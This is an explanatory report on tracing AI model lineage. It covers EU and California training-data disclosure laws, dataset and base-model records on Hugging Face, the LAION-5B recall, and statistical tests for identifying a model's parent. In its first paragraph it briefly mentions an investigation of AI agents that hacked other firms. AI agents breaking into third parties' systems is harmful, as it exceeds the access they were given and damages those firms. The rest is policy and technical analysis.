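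The AI Office has begun enforcement by sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes that the office now expects them to have their documentation ready. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns AI agents that hacked other firms, so it will probably reveal little about how strictly the office interprets the documentation rules.

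### California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers a narrower subject than the AI Act but applies to more of the developers in a model's lineage. Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 3111 has required the developer of a generative AI system to document its training data on its own website before making the system available to Californians. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It applies again whenever a developer substantially modifies a system, which can include fine-tuning.

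Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts twelve required topics. They include the datasets' sources or owners, size and type, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when they were collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The topics do not include parent models. The requirements have no minimum company size and no general exemption for models with public weights.

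The start-up is therefore a developer under this law if a downloadable model counts as an AI system. It would then have to disclose that it used synthetic data, so ward-chat's supplier would learn that the "patient conversations" were not real. It might also have to name the writer model's owner as a source of the dataset, although it could try to avoid this by arguing that it had created the dataset itself.

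The supplier's position is odder because the law, read literally, would make it describe its test questions but not the patient dialogues. The law covers a system only if it is for use by members of the public, and California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3110* excludes a hospital's medical staff from that group. The law would probably not cover a version of ward-chat for doctors alone, but patients use this one. "The developer" must document the data it used for training, and AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an archive copy of the bill, shows that training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer. The supplier tested the chatbot but never trained it.

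The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law requires a "high-level" summary without defining the term, and has no compliance mechanism or trade secret protection. Penalties would have to come from other legislation, most likely California's Unfair Competition Law. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. A later bill amended section 3111, but in the text AGORA reproduces, the opening duty is unchanged except for a grammatical correction.

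The main uncertainty is a lawsuit by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. xAI argues that California's law compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. It says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

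A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The company appealed, and the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more information about these systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the hearing on 18 November, one appeal judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty remains in effect. The ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but its reasoning could matter for lineage rules, because a developer may also regard the name of a parent model as a trade secret.

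### Who owes what in the chatbot's lineage

The following table shows how both laws apply to the seven parties if every model is on the EU market, is available to Californians, and counts as an AI system under AB 2013, and if every model except the writer model is free and open source.

| Party | EU duties for general-purpose models | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (base model) | Copyright policy and public training summary | Post documentation of its training data |
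| University group (medical model) | None | Post documentation of the exam questions |
| AI company (writer model) | All four duties | Post documentation of its own training data |
| Start-up (conversation model) | None | Post documentation of the dialogues, including that they are synthetic |
| Hobbyist (merged model) | None | Probably nothing to disclose, because merging used no data |
| User who compressed the model | None | Probably nothing to disclose, unless the user tested the model on data |
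| Ward-chat's supplier | None, though high-risk duties may apply from August 2028 | On a literal reading, only its own test data |

California's law applies to the start-up, where the error began, but the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models do not. Neither law clearly requires the hobbyist or the user who compressed the model to name the models they started from. If either had left this information off the download page, the supplier could not have followed the pages back to the start-up's disclosure.

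## Records of training data

Developers rarely name their training data in a form that a program can search. On Hugging Face, fewer than one model in ten lists any training dataset. The public summaries that EU law requires are becoming more common, but most are too vague to show whether a particular web page or image went into a model. Some developers prefer not to disclose their data, and even for those who are willing, a dataset is harder to identify than a software package.

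### Why a dataset is harder to list than a package

Anyone who knows the name "unpackit 3.0.1" can fetch the same file the supplier used. The start-up's 50,000 patient dialogues are nearly as easy to identify, because they fit in one file that the start-up could name and hash. The base model's training data is much harder to identify exactly.

Large language models learn mostly from web crawls, which are copies of pages that a program collects by following links. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes new crawls containing billions of pages. A training record that lists "Common Crawl" without a date therefore doesn't identify which crawl was used, just as a software record that lists "unpackit" without a version number doesn't identify which release was used.

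Developers also discard most of a crawl before training. Suppose the laboratory starts with 3 billion pages, keeps the 40% in languages it wants, keeps the best-written 30% of those, and has 60% left after removing duplicates:

3 billion × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 216 million pages

The laboratory used about 7% of the crawl, so a publisher that finds its page in the crawl doesn't know whether the model was trained on it. Another developer with different filters might keep a largely different 7%, and both could truthfully describe their data as "Common Crawl, filtered".

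Datasets also contain other datasets. The Pile, a text collection from 2020, combines 22 smaller ones, including Books3, a set of pirated books that its host later took down. A developer who lists only The Pile has used Books3 without naming it, much as ward-chat contains unpackit because modelrun needs it. The licence study *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) lists The Pile among the most widely reused datasets. According to Safronov and colleagues, CycloneDX cannot express relationships between datasets, such as one being part of another. They propose grouping individually hashed datasets into a signed "DataPack".

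Publishers of image datasets often distribute only web addresses and captions and leave users to download the pictures. Two developers who download them a year apart will get different images, because websites delete and replace files, yet the list of links and its hash will be identical.

### Synthetic data as a dependency

A record of the patient dialogues should include the name and exact version of the model that wrote them, the instructions the start-up gave it, and any filtering of the results. The start-up also has to keep the file of dialogues, because nobody could reliably recreate them from this information. AI companies retire old models, and text generation usually involves some random choice.

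Synthetic data can also make a lineage graph appear to loop. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may add a model's outputs to a dataset and train the model's next version on it. If the writer model's owner did this, a record without version numbers would show the writer model as its own ancestor. Adding version numbers would remove the loop, because the record would then show version 1 leading to the dialogues and the dialogues leading to version 2.

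The same study found 1,416 cases on Hugging Face in which a developer had entered a model's name in the dataset field. Some were probably mistakes. Others may have come from developers who trained on a model's outputs and had no better field for recording that.

A developer may not know that a dataset is partly synthetic, because recent web crawls contain a lot of unlabelled machine-written text. A laboratory that trains on such a crawl cannot honestly state that its data contains no synthetic text, even if it generated none itself.

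### How much detail to record

A record can describe the same data at several levels of detail:

| Level | Example | Question it can answer | Cost or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source category | "Web pages and synthetic text" | Did the developer use synthetic data at all? | Almost none |
| Named dataset and version | Patient dialogues, version 1.0 | Which models used a dataset that proved faulty? | Little work, but it may show rivals where to find good data |
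| File | The name, date and hash of each file | Did two developers use exactly the same copy? | Easy to automate during training, hard to reconstruct later |
| Individual item | A hash or address for every page, image or dialogue | Did this particular page go into training? | A large index that may expose personal data, copyrighted works or the location of illegal material |

Storage is unlikely to be a major obstacle. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for the 50,000 dialogues would need 1.6 megabytes, and those for 5.85 billion images would need 187 gigabytes. The latter would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

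Exposure is the more serious problem. Publishing hashes instead of the items only partly solves it, because someone could hash every possible telephone number and see which appear in the index. Exact hashes also miss altered copies, because resizing an image changes its hash completely.

The EU's template for public summaries mostly works at the first two levels. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a summary must cover every stage of training, but that providers need only describe some datasets "in a general manner". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the template accepts broad ranges for size and composition. Open Future, which had proposed its own blueprint, wanted exact figures. These would help researchers who study what models learn from, but would do little for the hospital, which needs to know which model wrote the dialogues more than what percentage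 of the data was synthetic.

A sensible compromise would be for developers to publish dataset names, versions and file hashes, and to keep a private item-level index to answer specific questions. This works only while the developer is in business and willing to answer truthfully. Safronov and colleagues leave open how detailed the records should be.

### What developers declare on Hugging Face

Stalnaker and colleagues collected the public records of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets in July 2024. Only 75,516 of the model records, or 9.9%, listed a training dataset, although nearly all the models must have had one. Of those records, 85% listed a single dataset, and one listed 287.

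The researchers could not match 34,159 of the declared references, covering 4,755 distinct names, to any public dataset on the site. They suspect that some of these datasets had been deleted or made private, others were hosted elsewhere, and some entries were typing errors or usernames.

The share of models with a declared dataset was no higher a year later. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,922,385 models in August 2025, and *Don't Trust the Label* puts the share that declare training data at 7.1%. The site had more than doubled in size, and many of the new models may be compressed copies whose makers used no data of their own, so developers had not necessarily become more secretive.

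Popular models have better records. Jewitt and colleagues took the models that at least one user had "liked", added those models' declared ancestors, and could still link only 39,942 of the resulting 152,246 (26%) to an identifiable dataset.

Automatically generated AI bills of materials inherit these gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) scored 97,940 of them and found an average completeness of 54 out of 100. The bills usually identified the model but lacked AI-specific documentation.

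Developers sometimes leave a field empty but disclose the information elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined 26 models that can write computer code, together with the papers, dataset pages and other documents that the models' pages refer to, 77 documents in all. It used a language model to score each model's disclosure on 20 ethical topics, from licensing to fair wages, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average score was 1.77 for the models' own pages and 2.82 with the linked documents included, though these scores cover much more than training data.

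Developers declared no dataset in the field meant for it for 17 of the 26 models. For three of the other nine, all from the BigCode project, they named the pretraining data, the large body of material from which a model first learns. The remaining six had been trained further to follow instructions, and for five of these, developers named only the data from that later training. Xu and colleagues found the pretraining data for four of the five by following links to earlier models. The fifth, an IBM model, was listed as its own base model.

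A hospital that looked only at the field on the final model's page would therefore miss most of the training data even for some well-documented models. The sample included only official releases from established publishers, so the hobbyist's merged model probably has a worse record.

### Summaries under the EU AI Act

Large companies were slow to publish the training-data summaries that the AI Act has required for new models since August 2025. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) that neither OpenAI nor Google had published a meaningful one for its latest models. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

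The number then rose quickly. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, reported 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which AIAL had found a summary, but the December list also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The timing suggests that the threat of fines helped, though companies also released more models during those months.

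AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. Of the 80 summaries, it had graded 64:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

The best grades went mainly to smaller or non-profit developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. AIAL also could find no summary for 46 models that it believes need one.

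The grades reflect AIAL's own criteria, which give a lot of weight to the needs of copyright holders. But several of the faults it described in August would also hinder a search for defects. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which crawl they had used. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the template calls for this. Answers about synthetic data were often unclear. Google used one document for a family of models it had trained differently.

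*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average fell partly because the researchers changed many of the questions and added new companies, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which were in both editions, also lost 29, 37 and 14 points respectively.

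The index includes a question on companies' five largest sources of synthetic data and another on any model from which their own derives. Both help trace lineage, but a large developer could answer the first fully without mentioning a set of only 50,000 dialogues.

A company that is open overall may still not publish a record for each model. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but AIAL lists four of IBM's recent Granite models as missing summaries.

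### Licence labels without licences

A dataset's licence field can be filled in and still mislead. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that began publishing in 2023, traced more than 1,800 text datasets. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of its findings, the sites hosting the datasets omitted the licence in over 70% of cases. Jewitt and colleagues report that the project also found labels that allowed more uses than the datasets' creators had intended.

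Jewitt and colleagues then checked datasets and models whose labels name one of three permissive licences. These licences let anyone reuse the material if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. Of 1,015 datasets with these labels, 96.5% did not include the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub projects that used the models, 74.2% had both. Hugging Face lets developers choose a licence from a list, so they can add a label in seconds without including the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues consider it legally ambiguous whether the permission still holds without the text.

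Correct information can also be attached to the wrong model. BigCode's organisation page describes two generations of its StarCoder model. The first used a dataset of only permissively licensed code, and the second used a later version that also includes code with no licence. The language model in the ES-Trace audit cited the description of the later dataset as evidence about the earlier model.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

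In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. LAION took the links from Common Crawl and discarded poor matches using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The makers of several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, trained them on parts of the list.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford team.

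Nobody could have compiled a complete list of the models trained on LAION-5B, because most developers had not declared any training dataset, and those who had might have listed LAION-5B under another name. For example, the page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 lists "LAION-2B (en)", the part of LAION-5B with English captions. A search for "LAION-5B" finds that model only if some record links the two names.

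The withdrawal of LAION-5B may have made references to it harder to match. The dataset was offline when Stalnaker and colleagues collected their data, and they suspect that deleted or private datasets explain some of the references they could not match. A host that removes a dataset should leave its page in place with a notice, because people most need to find that page by the dataset's name just after a recall.

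Following the links between models would have found more of the affected ones. In the July 2024 data, 2,438 models named Stable Diffusion 1.5 as their base model, and anyone who knew how that model was trained could have added all of them to the list. Such a search can identify affected models, but it can't show that the remaining models are unaffected.

Even a correct match leaves some doubt about whether a developer used the illegal images. Some of the links were probably dead by the time a given developer downloaded the pictures, and many developers used only part of the list. If a developer took a random 1% of LAION-5B while all the links worked, the chance of avoiding all 1,008 confirmed images would be

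0.99¹⁰⁰⁸ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 25,000. With a random 0.1%, the chance would rise to about 36%. For large random samples, then, the dataset's name is enough to justify a recall. For small samples, or for developers who filtered out sexual images first, only an item-level record from the day of the download could settle the question.

A recall works well for copies of the dataset. Holders can compare their copies with the corrected version and delete whatever LAION removed, and developers who have not started training can switch to the new version. A recall does much less for finished models, because nobody can remove a few images from the weights. The owner can retrain the model, block certain outputs or stop distributing it. Thiel recommended retiring models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, where feasible. Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging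 Face in August 2024, but other people's copies remained available.

In August 2026, AIAL found that the EU summaries rarely describe what a provider does when a public data source, such as Books3, is taken down.

### Which SBOM lessons hold

Recording inputs during processing matters even more for data than for software, because an image downloaded in 2022 may no longer exist at the same address. The program that downloads, filters or generates data should record the source, date, settings and resulting hashes as it runs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* describes software that records a model's state before, during and after a run and links hashes of the outputs to that record. The researchers did not test it on anything like a web crawl.

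The distinction between unknown and withheld information also applies to datasets, but dataset fields need more options. A blank dataset field on Hugging Face can mean that the developer used no new data, does not know what the data was, refuses to say, described it in a paper, or forgot. At present, ward-chat's supplier sees the same blank in every case. With more options, the user who compressed the merged model could enter "none", and the start-up could enter "synthetic, source withheld".

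Buyers should be as wary of filled-in fields in data records as in SBOMs. *Position*, a conference paper on supply-chain risks in open models, explores ways for publishers to sign their models and prove certain properties of their datasets. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the start-up signed a record describing its dialogues as "patient conversations", the record would still be misleading.

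Checking a record's content requires access to the training data. An auditor could draw 300 training files at random and look for each one in the developer's record. If all 300 were there, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the record omitted fewer than 1% of the files. The auditor would have to draw the files from the storage that the training program read, because a developer could leave the same files out of both the record and a folder prepared for the audit.

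## Records of fine-tuning, merging and distillation

On Hugging Face, developers can fill in one field to name the model they started from, but only about a quarter of the site's models have that entry. When it is missing, outsiders can often identify the original model by comparing models' weights or outputs. Distillation is much harder to detect, so documenting it depends almost entirely on the developer who did it.

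### The base-model field

Each model card on Hugging Face can start with a block of labelled entries that programs can read. One of them, "base_model", names the parent or parents. For the merged model behind the hospital chatbot, the hobbyist would write:

```yaml
base_model:
- example/medical-model
- example/conversation-model
base_model_relation: merge
```

If the developer leaves out the last line, Hugging Face infers the relation. The site shows the parents on the model's page, and visitors can search for every model that declares a given parent. This works much like the dependency links in an SBOM.

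The `base_model` field is optional, and *modelDNA* points out that nobody verifies it. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in gaps by hand. In *Add base_model metadata*, Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed the entry for another developer's model as a single edit, which was accepted.

Even a correct entry gives only the parent model's name. If the laboratory replaces that model's files in June, an entry written in March will lead readers to the wrong weights.

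### What a complete entry would hold

An engineer investigating the conversation model would need to know exactly what the start-up did:

| Information | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parent | The base model's name and the hash of its weights file | The laboratory may have changed the files since |
| Method | Low-rank adapter, added into the weights | Readers can't tell how the start-up changed the model |
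| Data | Patient dialogues 1.0, with a hash, written by the writer model | The writer model drops out of the lineage |
| Settings | Three passes through the data, learning rate, adapter size | Nobody can repeat the training to test a correction |
| Order of steps | Train the adapter, then add it to the weights | Readers may reconstruct a different model |

The order of merging and compressing can change the result. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the medical model and 0.40 in the conversation model, and a crude compression program rounds to the nearest 0.25. Merging first by averaging the weights gives 0.35, which rounds to 0.25. Compressing first gives 0.25 and 0.50, which average 0.375.

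The programs that fine-tune, merge and distill models already have most of the information needed to record a model's lineage. The merging program mergekit, for example, works from a configuration file, and some developers publish theirs.

### How many models declare a parent

*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable base-model information for 25.8%. The researchers needed to know models' parents to store them efficiently, because a derived model takes up less space as a list of differences from a similar model. This information was missing for 54.3% of the top fifth of models by downloads and for over 88% of those below the 40th percentile.

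Some models have no declared parent because they are base models, but Lan and colleagues put fine-tuned models at 99.6% of all models on the site by 2025. If both figures are roughly right, about two million derived models have no declared parent. According to *modelDNA*, an earlier count found that over 60% of models had no documented parents. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) describes most public models as "effectively lost".

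Some developers leave the field blank but name the parent in the text of the page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested whether this text helps identify the parent, using 2,055 links between derived models and their base models and pages without the structured entries. A program ranked the possible parents of each model, scoring 1 if the right one came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Using only the pattern of known links between models and other items on the site, it averaged 0.549. Putting models named in the page text at the top of the list raised the average to 0.831. But the test included only models with known parents, and developers who leave the field blank may also write less on the page.

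### Wrong and imprecise entries

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) filtered out unusable entries that gave a generic name, gave the location of a file on a local computer, or listed the model as its own parent. Lan and colleagues add that users often copy these details from other models' pages.

A plausible entry can also name the wrong model. Ritch checked 101 declared parents by comparing weights and found two models that appeared unrelated to the parents they listed. One of them, Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, lists a model with a billion parameters as its parent. Its maker may have produced it by cutting the parent down, which can make related models look unrelated on Ritch's measure.

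In 11 other cases the declared parent was a relative, but a different model was a closer match. Eight of these came from one project that listed Qwen3-1.7B, a version trained to follow instructions, as the parent. On Ritch's scale, where unrelated models are about 1.57 apart, the eight models were 0.287 from Qwen3-1.7B but 0.003 to 0.004 from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before that training. Ritch does not call the entries wrong. If they are, a defect introduced by the instruction training would wrongly cast suspicion on all eight models.

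### How long the chains are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* mapped the declared links among 1.86 million models. For fine-tuning alone, it counted 191,072 parent–child pairs, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Some models were nearly 40 generations deep when other kinds of derivation were included.

Real chains are probably longer, because one missing declaration makes a single family look like two, but most people use models near the start of a chain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations from their origin. The hospital's compressed model is three steps from its base model, which is unusual but not rare.

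On average, a derived model's card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may be good enough if it links to a detailed one, so brevity matters most when the card also omits the parent's name.

### Licences along the chain

Of 320,065 declared parent–child links in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 14.98% joined models with different licences. If each link had that chance of a change, independently of the others, a chain of three links would have at least one change about 39% of the time:

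1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39

Most licence changes are from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, when developers change the licence on a model derived from one under Google's Gemma licence, they most often label it Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence requires developers to pass on a copy of its terms and prohibits some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Someone who downloads a relabelled model sees no sign of these conditions, and the developer who changed the label may have broken them. Some changes are legitimate, because a model's owner can release a later version on less restrictive terms.

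This could become a bigger problem. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that downloads are shifting from open-use licences towards licences with acceptable-use policies, so there are more conditions to lose. In other chains, licences are missing rather than changed. Jewitt and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, counted 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Ward-chat's supplier therefore can't rely on the compressed model's label and would have to check each ancestor.

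### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to its parent's, while models trained separately have unrelated weights. One simple test measures the cosine similarity between two models' weights, which is near 1 if the models are closely related and near 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* found a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a four-bit copy of it, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always sampling the same positions so that it compares corresponding weights.

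The same samples can reveal the proportions of a merge. Take just two weights:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Medical model | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Conversation model | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Merged model | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The medical model differs from the base by 0.04 in the first weight, and the conversation model by 0.06 in the second. The merged model has half of each difference, so the hobbyist mixed the two equally. With real models, *modelDNA* finds the proportions that best fit about half a million sampled weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

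Both tools made few errors in tests. *modelDNA* identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in a small benchmark and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. Ritch's method found 82 of 83 known parent–child pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of models from different laboratories. In the pair it missed, the child was a Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then trained by distillation.

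A 1% error rate is low for checking one suspected parent but high for searching a whole site. Hugging Face had 441,895 text-generation models in November 2026, according to Ritch. If 100 of them descended from a faulty model, a search at that threshold would find about 99 of them, along with about 4,400 unrelated models. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but might miss more descendants. The 107 comparisons without a false alarm don't rule out a higher error rate, because a true rate of nearly 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

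A false match between two models can harm the developer accused of copying. In July 2025, anonymous analysts reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the analysis disappeared from its public site, and no neutral party could repeat it. *modelDNA* therefore treats a false accusation as the worst error and reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation.

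### Which model came first

A small distance between two models shows that they are related, but not which is the parent, because the distance is the same in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to tell parent from child.

For the two weights above, the changes from the base model to the medical and conversation models are (0.04, 0) and (0, 0.06). These are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The changes from the medical model to the base and conversation models are (−0.04, 0) and (−0.04, 0.06). Both undo the medical training, so their cosine is 0.55. The starting point with the lower cosine, here the base model, is probably the parent.

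The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families, and it recovered the order of all five fine-tuning chains tested. However, it requires a third related model and assumes the family is already known. The researchers took their answer key from declarations on Hugging Face, so mistakes in the key may explain some of the apparent errors and some of the apparent successes.

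### Testing whether outputs agree more than chance allows

The hospital may be able to send questions to a model without having its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation:

1. Choose random snippets of text that have no obvious continuation.
2. Give them to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated "control" models.
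3. Record the first word or part of a word that each model produces.
4. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent (μ) and with each control (μᵢ).
5. Check whether μ is higher than every μᵢ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose that on 1,000 snippets the suspect agrees with the base model 42% of the time and with the most similar control 35% of the time. The two rates average p = 0.385, and a standard test for comparing proportions gives

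z = (0.42 − 0.35) ÷ √(2 × 0.385 × 0.615 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.2

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 6 times in 10,000. The tester repeats the calculation for every control, which creates more chances for a fluke, so the Holm–Bonferroni method is used to correct for this. With ten controls, it requires the smallest probability to be below 0.5% and relaxes the limit step by step to 5% for the largest. Here the largest probability, from the most similar control, is 0.06%, so all ten pass and the test reports a match.

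With 3,000 snippets per model, 90 to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones. The two benchmarks contained over 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. When Li and colleagues reran the test on their own models, it found 146 of 160 true relationships and reported one false match.

The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance in the choice of snippets. A model can also agree with another unusually often for reasons other than descent. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two independent medical models that answer alike because they do the same job. Using more snippets made this problem worse, because the test began to pick up weaker resemblances. Poor controls also led to many false matches. With only four controls chosen at random, 55% of matches were correct on one benchmark and fewer than 10% on the other. To test ward-chat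 fairly, the hospital would need other medical chatbots as controls.

A developer who kept a log of the order of its training examples could use a stronger test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on language models retaining traces of that order, with later examples partly overwriting earlier ones. Developers shuffle the examples, so an independent model should show no connection with the order. If a suspect model does, it probably descends from the original. The method can also test text that a model has written, but only someone who knows the training order can use it.

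None of these methods is secure against a developer who tries to hide a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues do not address this problem, Ritch did not test for it, and *modelDNA* acknowledges that evasion attacks have defeated fingerprints researchers once thought robust.

### Why distillation leaves little trace

The start-up adjusted the base model's weights to make the dialogues more likely, without using the writer model's weights. The resulting weights are therefore still close to the base model's and show no connection to the writer model.

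Ritch measured how far real distilled models were from their base models and their teachers. The median distance was 0.478 from the base models and 1.568 from the teachers. The distance from the teachers was the same as that between independent models from different laboratories, but it comes from only four pairs because the other three teachers were closed models with no weights to compare.

Ritch recommends adding a comparison of outputs, which makes sense in principle because a distilled model learns to imitate its teacher. But in the results Ritch reports for one such method, PhyloLM, it did not place distilled models closer to their teachers. The median distance from the teacher was 0.987 for distilled models and 0.796 for the base models before distillation. With only seven cases and very wide margins of error, these results don't show that distillation moved models away from their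 teachers, but they do mean that the method shouldn't be relied on to detect distillation.

The owner of the teacher model may have better evidence, such as records of who bought a large number of answers, but outsiders usually can't check this evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Comparing weights could not settle such a claim, even if both companies published theirs.

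### Cursor's undisclosed base model

In a better-documented case six months earlier, Moonshot's model was the one reused. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying in its announcement that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer called Fynn noticed an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in the responses from Cursor's servers.

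eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it for an explanation. Moonshot said Cursor had permission to use Kimi through a commercial partnership, so the problem was that Cursor had not disclosed the model's origin. One of Cursor's founders acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about later models. Cursor then named Kimi in a technical paper, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists the additional training data for the next version, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed.

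Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Its own training would then have used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, far above the one-third threshold at which the EU treats a fine-tuner as a provider. That much training also makes a parent model hard to detect. In Ritch's data, long continued training moved models a median distance of 1.441 from their parents, nearly the distance between unrelated models. A leftover name may therefore have revealed a parent model that a statistical test would have missed.

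Similar clues exposed two other models that year, according to Huxiu's *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026). Developers found the name of the Chinese company DeepSeek in the configuration file of Rakuten AI 3.0 within hours of its release by the Japanese company Rakuten. In September, the Saudi company HUMAIN advertised its M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that it had exactly as many parameters as MiniMax M3, and the person who had announced HUMAIN's model then confirmed that it was built on MiniMax's. Such clues are useful, but a developer who wants to hide a parent model can easily delete a name.

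### Which links the hospital could recover

| Link | Can the developer declare it on Hugging Face? | Could an outsider infer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model → medical model | Yes | Yes, from the weights |
| Base model → conversation model | Yes | Yes, from the weights |
| Writer model → conversation model | Only in free text, because the field has no option for distillation | Probably not |
| Medical and conversation models → merged model | Yes, as a list of two parents | Yes, including the proportions, if both parents are still available |
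| Merged model → compressed model | Yes | Yes, from the weights |
| Compressed model → ward-chat | No, unless the supplier publishes a page for its product | From the weights if the hospital can open the file; otherwise perhaps from the outputs |

The hospital needs two declarations to trace the compressed model back to the conversation model, one from the user who compressed the model and one from the hobbyist. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 21% at the declaration rate for models in the top fifth by downloads (45.7%), and about 7% at the site-wide rate (25.8%).

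If the declarations are missing, the hospital can compare weights, but only with models that somebody thinks to include. *modelDNA*'s reference collection covers 37 foundation models, so it might well identify the base model but not the intermediate ones. Even with the right candidates, the order of the middle steps could be hard to establish. Ritch's measurements suggest that the compressed model would lie about 0.26 from the merged model and 0.30 from each of the merged model's parents, which is a small difference to rely on when deciding who has to fix an error.

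The output test is a weaker fallback. Ward-chat probably adds its own instructions to every question, which would change the answers and make the model look less like its parent.

### Compared with copied code

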